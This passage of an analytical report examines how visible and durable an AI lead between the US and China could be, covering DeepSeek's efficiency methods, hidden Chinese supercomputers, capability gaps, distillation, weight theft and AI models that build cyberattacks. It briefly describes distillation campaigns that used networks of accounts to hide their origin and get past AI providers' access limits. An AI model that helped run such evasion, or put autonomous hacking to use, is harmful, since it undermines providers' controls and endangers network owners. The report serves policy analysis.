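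DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory and in theory double the speed, but they are coarse, and a single very large value can ruin the precision of every number that shares its scale. So the engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale and regularly moved running totals to more precise parts of the chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the error in test runs stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

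Communication was the hardest problem. The experts sat on GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between them, and without countermeasures the GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to at most four servers. A token crosses the slow connection to each server once, and faster links inside the server pass it to the right GPUs. The limit halves the worst-case time for sending a token between servers.

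A scheduling method called DualPipe hid most of the remaining delay by having the GPUs process one batch of data while sending another. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a single calculation across several GPUs, because that method needs very fast links between them.

R1, released in January 2025, added reasoning to V3. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes how it gave the base version of V3 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer then received a score relative to the rest of its group:

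A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, then each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An older method usually trains a second large network to estimate how well the model is doing. The group average replaces that network and takes almost no computation. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the accuracy of a first version trained this way rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

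### Which techniques answered the restrictions

| Technique | Mainly saves | Connection to the chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory | Weak; useful on any chip |
| Mixture of experts | Computation | Indirect; helps when chips are few |
| 8-bit training | Memory and computation | Indirect; helps when chips are few |
| Four-server limit and DualPipe | Communication | Partial; also useful on uncut chips |
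| No tensor parallelism | Communication | Direct; the slower links made it inefficient |
| Group scoring in R1 | Memory and computation | Weak; useful on any chip |

Only the second-to-last row is clearly a response to what Nvidia removed. Zhao and colleagues present the four-server limit as a response too, but it mainly reduces traffic between servers, and Nvidia's cut affected the links inside them. The limit might suit the H100 better. Links inside a server are about four times as fast as links between servers on the H800, but would be about nine times as fast on the H100, which makes it more worthwhile to route traffic through them.

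The other techniques helped a company that could deploy only 2,000 GPUs, but they would have helped any company whose budget was too small for its goals. Zhao and colleagues describe cost as the main obstacle for small teams. Latent attention and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts had also already appeared in its previous model, V2. The chip restrictions probably pushed an already frugal company to economize further. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with 16,000 GPUs, so the evidence falls well short of showing that the restrictions forced it to invent a new kind of AI.

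### What the $5.6 million covered

The V3 report puts the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went into the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens. All the GPU hours together equal about 57 days on the whole cluster.

DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Because it is only hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. DeepSeek lists the additional cost of R1's reinforcement learning separately.

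The $5.6 million covers only one successful run by a team that already knew what worked. The team had first tested its techniques on smaller models, including tests of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. A rival who reads the report can skip many of those trials, so $5.6 million is closer to the cost of copying V3 than to the cost of inventing it. Anyone who took it as the full cost of catching up with American companies would have greatly underestimated how much computing China needs.

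### Why R1 shocked Washington

Langan Riekhof and Lin, who use DeepSeek as their main example of strategic surprise, argue that papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, so there was no shortage of information. The timing supports their argument, since DeepSeek had published V3's design, chips and training cost in December 2024, weeks before R1 caused alarm in Washington.

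They blame the shock on officials, who did not talk often enough with the university and company researchers who knew more about Chinese AI, and on observers of China, who failed to imagine that engineers there might take a different approach. Programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to particular hardware, but the practice fell out of favor as chips got faster and cheaper, and people came to assume that better hardware was always the answer.

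Their evidence that most AI researchers were not shocked is weaker. They cite a discussion among Stanford faculty from February 2025, after R1's release, when it was easy to believe one had expected it. Forecasts from before January would be more convincing. But their main point does not depend on anyone having predicted R1. The relevant papers were public, and officials in Washington were still surprised. More joint research with China would have done little to prevent that, because the missing conversations were between Americans.

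Another explanation is that the restrictions themselves produced the surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin partly agree, writing that the loss of advanced chips led Chinese engineers to focus on software that got around the shortage. The controls may also have made officials overconfident, because someone who regards chips as a chokepoint has reason to expect little from a country that lacks them. However, most of DeepSeek's techniques were useful regardless of the rules, so the restrictions can explain only part of the surprise. A US House committee also accused DeepSeek of subverting export controls. If the company had chips it did not disclose, outsiders misjudged its supplies as well as its skill.

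Supporters of the controls, by contrast, think the restrictions have kept the gap from closing and that it would shrink quickly without them, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Supporters also think DeepSeek showed what a good team can do with a few thousand American chips, and they worry about what it could do with many more.

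The two explanations are compatible, and some in the Chinese industry seem to feel the shortage keenly. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

### From Nvidia to Huawei

DeepSeek's first response to the controls tied it more closely to American hardware. To speed up communication between GPUs, its engineers wrote instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and tuned V3's arithmetic to the quirks of the H800. This work is hard to move to another company's chips.

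The move has nevertheless begun, mainly to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In June 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* described how to run DeepSeek's models on a large Huawei system. In December 2026, TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, its V4.1 Flash model already serves substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). DeepSeek published the code, so engineers anywhere can see how it adapted the model.

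Running a finished model is easier than training one, and outsiders know less about how Chinese companies train. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses company disclosures, supply-chain data and engineering estimates to examine whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. It also examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 in its report on that model, so outsiders have lost some visibility since then, though only a modest amount.

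Software is a large part of why the switch is slow. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, whenever they can get them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, emphasizes that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some. If this shift continues, Chinese engineers will increasingly develop techniques for chips that few Americans have used, and Americans will find it harder to test those techniques or judge their potential.

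China's larger problem is quantity. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia by how much fast memory each can get for its chips and how much computing each delivers per gigabyte of that memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and nearly 3 times as much computing per gigabyte, which together give it roughly 200 times Huawei's computing output. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times as Chinese memory production grows, but its lead in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, leaving it with about 100 times Huawei's output. China as a whole is less far behind than Huawei, because it also has imported chips and other suppliers, and because Nvidia sells to the whole world.

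Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

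### Whether scarce computing rules out a hidden leap

A breakthrough that depends on sheer scale looks unlikely to come from China soon. A training run larger than any American one would need far more chips than China seems able to gather in one place. A site that size would also be hard to hide, since analysts outside China were able to estimate the capacity of the site at Horinger.

An advance in efficiency would be much harder to spot. V3 needed 2,048 GPUs for 57 days, and a cluster that size attracts little attention. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a system that identifies the customers. Estimates of China's total computing power also rely on the chips' peak speed, which does not measure how well the software uses them.

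If Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, a Chinese company that used the whole site would need a method about 14 times as efficient to match a run that used all of Colossus 2. That is a large gain, but DeepSeek's V3 already needed only about a tenth of the operations per token of Llama 3.1 405B. Once Americans learn of an efficient method, however, they can use it too, and their larger supply of chips puts them ahead again. An efficiency advance could therefore surprise the United States, but it would give China a lasting lead only if the method stayed secret, and DeepSeek published its methods.

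Scarcity also makes such methods harder to find, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. DeepSeek tried its techniques on small models first because full-scale tests used too much computing power, and some ideas that fail in a small model might work in a large one. It is hard to say whether this drawback outweighs the extra incentive to save computing power. More of it would probably have helped DeepSeek find good ideas faster, even if the company had wasted some.

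Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a practical tool, rather than artificial general intelligence, and that they are developing everything from chips to applications. If so, a Chinese surprise is more likely to involve cheap AI in factories, services or weapons than a single superior model. On balance, scarce computing power makes a hidden breakthrough less likely. Any that still occurred would come from new methods or uses, which are harder to see from outside but easier to copy.

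### The supercomputers that left the public list

Chip restrictions can also reduce visibility more directly, by giving a country a reason to hide its machines. China's withdrawal from the TOP500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a clear example. The list began in 1993 and now appears every June and November. Operators join it by running a standard mathematical test and submitting the result. Chinese machines led the list from 2013 to 2017.

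The United States then restricted exports to China's supercomputing centers and suppliers. *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organizations were on the US blacklist by 2022. An anonymous Chinese scientist told the newspaper that China had "halted indefinitely" its reports to the TOP500 because of trade frictions with the United States.

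Accounts differ on when this happened. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates it to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. They may be describing different events. A Chinese machine led the list in 2017 and not again until 2026, while China seems to have held back its fastest new machines from about 2021 and may have stopped submitting altogether by 2023.

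Information about the hidden machines still became public. The Next Platform, a trade publication, heard in April 2021 about test results from March, and reported in October that two Chinese supercomputers had passed one exaflop, or a quintillion calculations per second. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reported further details from a conference talk by the technology analyst David Kahaner. According to the same publication's *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*, the machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, were believed to sustain about 1.05 and 1.3 exaflops.

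Both machines also appeared in papers that Chinese scientists submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. In 2022, an American machine, Frontier, became the first on the public list to reach an exaflop, more than a year after the reported Chinese tests.

So experts outside China learned of the machines within months but could no longer be sure of their speed. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that he had received no test results for either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* doubted the reported speeds because OceanLight had seemed too slow in a different calculation. That was weak evidence, since programs vary in how well they use a machine, but there was no official result to settle the matter.

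These leaks also depended on scientists wanting recognition for their work. They would have had much less reason to publish if the machine had been built for codebreaking or weapons design.

China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflops, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, the leading American machine, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine is a good example of separation leading to a different kind of machine. It has no GPUs; instead, its designers built units for the matrix arithmetic used in AI into general-purpose processors. It did less well on a test closer to AI work, coming fourth with less than half of El Capitan's speed.

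The computer scientist Lockwood lists research papers from April and May 2026 that described LineShine before the June list. A month before that list, TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) gave its speed as up to 1.54 exaflops, well below the official result. The core count in the title also conflicts with the article's own figures for processors and cores, which multiply to 12.45 million. The supercomputing analyst Addison Snell told Reuters that he was surprised by China's decision to submit LineShine, but not by its speed.

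China's return to openness was also selective. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine's memory, network and software in detail but notes that China did not disclose who made the processor or how. LineShine was still the only big new Chinese machine on the November TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). Most of the large American cloud companies do not submit their AI systems to the list either, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

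Tom's Hardware suggests that China could risk showing LineShine because the machine contains no Western parts that Washington could cut off. If so, China has most to gain from hiding machines while they still depend on foreign suppliers. As it replaces those suppliers, it may become more willing to show its machines.

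## Estimating how long an AI lead could stay hidden and last

In 2026, Chinese companies have taken roughly three to seven months to match the AI models that American companies release. If a secret advance gave its owner a lead no longer than that, the owner would have to turn it into lasting power very quickly. But these figures come from released models, which rivals can use and study. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased models.

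### The lead-time test

A lead can be decisive only if it satisfies this inequality:

T_hidden + T_match > T_power

T_hidden is the time from the day the capability first works until the rival notices it. T_match is the time the rival then needs to match or offset it. T_power is the time the leader needs, starting from the day the capability first works, to turn it into lasting power. Offsetting can be quicker than matching. For example, a country that cannot build an AI system for breaking into computer networks may still be able to repair or disconnect its own most important networks.

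The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Months | Slow payoff | Fast payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the rival | 2 | 9 |
| Rival's time to match or offset | 5 | 12 |
| Total lead | 7 | 21 |
| Time needed to gain lasting power | 24 | 15 |
| Could the lead be decisive? | No | Yes |

In the slow case, even if separation doubled the hidden time, the lead would last only 9 of the 24 months it needs. In the fast case, closer ties that let the rival notice after 2 months instead of 9 would cut the lead to 14 months, just short of the 15 it needs. How soon the rival notices therefore decides the outcome only when the lead's expected length is already fairly close to the length it needs.

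The left side is also an upper limit, because it assumes the rival starts work only after noticing the lead. In AI, the rival is usually already working on the same problem and may solve it without learning that the leader solved it first.

T_power is the hardest of these times to estimate. Armed forces probably need years to make use of better AI, as The Cipher Brief argued. Gaining power through the economy looks slow too, and it is unclear which country would do it faster. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. It also cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Cyberattacks could bring results much sooner, since software can be used the day it is ready.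 But defenders eventually fix the vulnerabilities that attackers use, so successful attacks might not bring lasting power.

### How to measure a capability gap

The best evidence on T_match comes from the capability gap, the time by which one group of models trails another in reaching the same measured performance. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates it for open-weight models like this:

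gap = today − first day a public closed model reached the same score

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

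The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So the gap between open and closed models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights, and is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. China may have stronger unpublished models. Still, few people dispute that China is behind. Even Moonshot conceded in its technical report on the earlier Kimi K3 that the model trailed the strongest American closed models, as the Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong pointed out in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

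The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. An average over several releases is steadier. Using its own index of general capability, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026.

Trend lines can mislead too. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models would catch up completely on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, and repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, across which the average gap had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of three months, so the open models had not caught up.

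Public tests probably make followers look closer than they are. Developers can train for a test whose questions are public, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Private tests may also cover harder or less common skills, so training on public questions may not explain the whole difference. Comparisons over several years are also difficult because models eventually master old tests. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open models into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

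Using any of these numbers for T_match has a more basic problem. They measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, while T_match is how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. The two are the same only if both sides keep up their pace. The followers in these comparisons could also use the leaders' models all along, and matching something nobody outside the company has tried would probably take longer.

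### Why the gap in cybersecurity is longer

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, a gap about twice as long as the one Raschka found.

Much of the difference comes from what the two indexes measure. A general index averages many skills, so a model can score well on it and still be far behind in one of them. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested its hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*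 (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

But the cyber gap is sometimes the shorter one. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cybersecurity. That is a general gap of about six months and a cyber gap of about four. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but a gap of almost seven months on long simulated attacks. UK AISI treats the longer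 gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, it had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

Even within cybersecurity, how a Chinese model compares with a US one depends on the test. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. It scored 54.4 percent at building attacks on Chrome flaws, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0 percent.

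Raschka's and Epoch's figures also describe different Chinese models, released about seven weeks apart. Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available. Anthropic at first gave its strongest hacking model of 2026 only to selected partners, and including such models will lengthen the measured gap. Six to seven months is the better estimate for judging a threat to computer networks, and three months for AI in general.

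### How rivals catch up

These gaps are short because a follower can skip much of the leader's work. The easiest way to do this is to read the leader's papers or download its models, as engineers everywhere could with DeepSeek's. American companies publish less, so Chinese companies have to find other ways.

One is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and collects the answers. The weaker model then learns to make those answers more likely. For a question x and the stronger model's answer y, training reduces

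loss = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the weaker model gives to that answer. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.7. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so an ordinary paid account is enough.

Chan told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had documented large distillation campaigns, and that OpenAI and Google had seen them run through networks of accounts that hid where the requests came from. Chan wanted the campaigns stopped but did not think they fully explained China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognize real innovations in Chinese papers. Chan said Chinese companies also stay close by using efficient methods, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

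Sources disagree about how good a distilled model can get. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that unauthorized copies do not reach the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Both views are plausible, because copied answers can bring a model close to the original, and the developer's own training can then take it further in particular skills.

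Theft could shorten T_match much more, because a rival that stole a model's weights could use that model almost at once. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's CSET, told a US congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights, training methods and chips. He thinks AI companies make good targets because many are young, have little experience with professional spies, and sell access to their technology on an enormous scale.

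It would not necessarily learn how to build the next one. Lohn compares this to stealing the design of an advanced chipmaking machine, which is of limited use without engineers who know how to keep the machine running. But he warns that companies are now writing down much of this know-how so AI agents can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

Hiring is the traditional way to get such tacit knowledge. Lohn notes that China has recruited researchers with generous offers and sometimes with coercion, and that American policies that drove foreign talent away have helped it do so.

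The easiest help to get from a rival is the knowledge that something is possible. A company that sees a rival succeed can put its money and best people on the same goal without wondering whether it is realistic.

| Route | Does separation block it? | Does company secrecy block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Hardly, as long as the papers stay public | Yes |
| Open weights | Hardly, unless governments ban the models | Yes |
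| Distillation | Partly; hidden accounts get around limits on access | Yes, for unreleased models |
| Hiring | Largely | Only partly; employees can leave |
| Theft | No, and it may add to the motive | Only partly |
| Knowing it is possible | Hardly | Only while nobody talks |

Separation mainly blocks hiring and leaves most of the other routes open. The law also does little to stop distillation. Lohn finds it unclear whether distillation violates existing US rules on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

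Further separation could also leave Americans knowing less about Chinese AI. Cai said that Washington was discussing measures such as restricting American firms from hosting Chinese models. Under a ban on commercial hosting, researchers could still download the weights, but far fewer engineers would work with the models every day.

### How Chinese companies responded to Claude Mythos Preview

A good test of these routes began on April 7, 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that day but held it back from commercial release. Anthropic describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Only selected defenders could use it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

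Chinese companies therefore learned that Mythos existed and roughly what it could do, but could not test or distill it. Lohn told the commission that month that if China wanted to know what Mythos could really do, "they have to steal it". There is no public evidence that anyone stole it.

Chinese companies responded within months. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the Chinese security company 360 said in June that its system for finding vulnerabilities had matched Mythos. The system combined several AI models with security data and automated tools. On August 14, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed the public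 release of the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, much as Anthropic had done.

Anthropic then tested the Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and concluded in September that it, too, could build complete attacks by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open Chinese models, but others found much the same. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

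The Mythos announcement probably helped Z.ai. Baptista and Chen describe GLM-5.3 as one of several Chinese products positioned as an answer to Mythos. But GLM-5.2 was already good at hacking in June, so Z.ai might well have built a similar model without the announcement, though perhaps later. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its new skills from further training on longer and more varied tasks. Satellite pictures of data centers would not have revealed this further training.

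Holding Mythos back still gave defenders about four months to fix software before a comparable Chinese model appeared. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap. In July, however, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts and failed to take control through any of the Chrome flaws.

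By August, Chinese developers were also comparing their models with newer American ones. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it published figures comparing the model with Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These reactions come from companies, which advertise what they can do. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its intelligence agencies learned about Mythos, or whether they knew of it before April 7.

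T_match was about four months for the general ability to build attacks, and somewhat longer for equal skill. T_hidden was however long Anthropic had the model before announcing it, though a company that wanted to keep a lead would not have announced it at all.

### What public scores miss

Some companies may already be withholding their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes models inside both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. We can't determine from anonymous accounts how many months ahead the unreleased models are. If the companies keep such models for internal use, the usual comparison between public American models and open Chinese ones will understate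 the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less computing power, so they are probably hiding less.

A model's abilities can also improve much more in a few months than an average score suggests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on the institute's hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run, though a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. A rival one generation behind might never have succeeded at a task its opponent could do every time.

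OpenAI itself provided the most detailed look at unpublished progress. In November 2026 it released its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better.

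In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these data for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, an improvement that used to take about 21 months takes three.

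That does not mean the models became useful seven times faster, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a general capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

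The prediction error, or loss, of OpenAI's models on the company's code seems to have begun falling faster in 2026, but two broad capability indexes show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a base model could improve a lot before its test scores showed it. It is also possible that better prediction of OpenAI's code matters less than the drop in loss suggests. Either way, someone who followed only public scores would not have known that the loss was falling so fast.

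### Company secrecy and separation between countries

People in China did not know OpenAI's loss figures before November, but neither did most people in the United States. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated to publish them because they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve and noted that AI companies rarely share such data (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

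More joint papers between American and Chinese universities would not have revealed either curve. Company secrecy can hide progress, and so can the separation of US and Chinese research. One way to tell which is the cause is to ask whether well-informed people in the same country knew about the progress. If they did not, the cause is company secrecy, and closer ties between the countries would help little. If they knew but people abroad did not, the cause is more likely separation.

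The same question applies to Chinese progress, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. The article appeared in June, just after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had startled much of Silicon Valley. Z.ai's competitors in Beijing may have been less surprised, because AI companies there hire from the same universities and from each other. But they would not have known the model's test results before the launch either, so the separation of US and Chinese research explains only part of the surprise.

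Company secrecy and the separation between the two countries reinforce each other. Secrets leak out of companies when people change jobs or talk to friends in the field. Separation stops many of these leaks from crossing the border, so a company's domestic competitors may hear of an advance months before a foreign rival does. Fear of foreign theft and distillation also gives companies a reason to be more secretive, which hides their work from others in their own country too.

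The existence of an advance is much harder to hide than the method behind it. Anyone in Beijing could read the Axios report the day it appeared and learn that American companies had much stronger unreleased models, but not how to build one. For models this important, T_hidden may therefore be short even when companies say nothing, while T_match is longer than for a model that rivals can use.

For one company's lead to become a national lead, the US government would also have to know about the model, get access to it and decide to use it against China, which would add to T_power. Company secrecy can delay the US government almost as much as it delays China.

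### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI did most of the work of improving AI. Suppose the amount of research that AI can do doubles at regular intervals in both countries, and one country stays a fixed number of months ahead. The leader's AI can then do more research than the follower's by a factor of

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

With a three-month lead and a doubling time of one year, the ratio is about 1.2. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead gives a ratio of 8, so the follower is much further behind in capability even though it is still three months behind.

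Faster research could also shorten T_power, since the leader could start using its AI sooner to design weapons, find security flaws or run factories. The effect would probably be largest where the work is mostly software, because factories and armies still take time to build.

AI systems that do research could shorten or lengthen T_match. The follower could use its own to copy the leader faster, but it could not distill the leader's best models if the leader kept them for its own research. These systems also need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so the country with more computing power would have an advantage. For now that is clearly the United States, which makes a self-accelerating American lead more plausible than a Chinese one.

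The evidence from 2026 is consistent with AI speeding up research, but does not show that AI is the main cause of recent progress. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration was possible but that it was too early to tell. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. But a model can be good at such tasks without making a whole company's research go faster.

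The fall in OpenAI's loss is the most striking evidence, and it has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits this explanation, because OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research, and the trend breaks at almost the same time.

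The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about test scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. AI coding agents, which many people credit for Anthropic's speed-up, were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Anthropic may have made the same change in training later.

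If these explanations are right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. If the loss keeps falling through 2027 at its 2026 pace, the case that AI is driving the research would become much stronger. Lorica writes that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. Outsiders can check this only if the companies keep publishing their figures.

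## Judging the risk from quantum computing and codebreaking

Most technological leads take years to add to a country's power, but a country that breaks a rival's encryption can start reading its secrets the same day. It also has a strong reason to hide this, since the rival will change its encryption once it finds out. British codebreakers read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War, and Britain kept this secret until the 1970s.

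Codebreaking is therefore the clearest case of an advance that is useful mainly while it stays secret. The hidden time in the lead-time inequality matters far more here than for a new AI model. Reading a rival's messages could help a country win a war, steal designs or find weak points in the rival's networks, though it does not by itself bring lasting power. A country could break codes with a quantum computer or with new mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems began to supply some of the mathematics.

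### What public-key encryption protects

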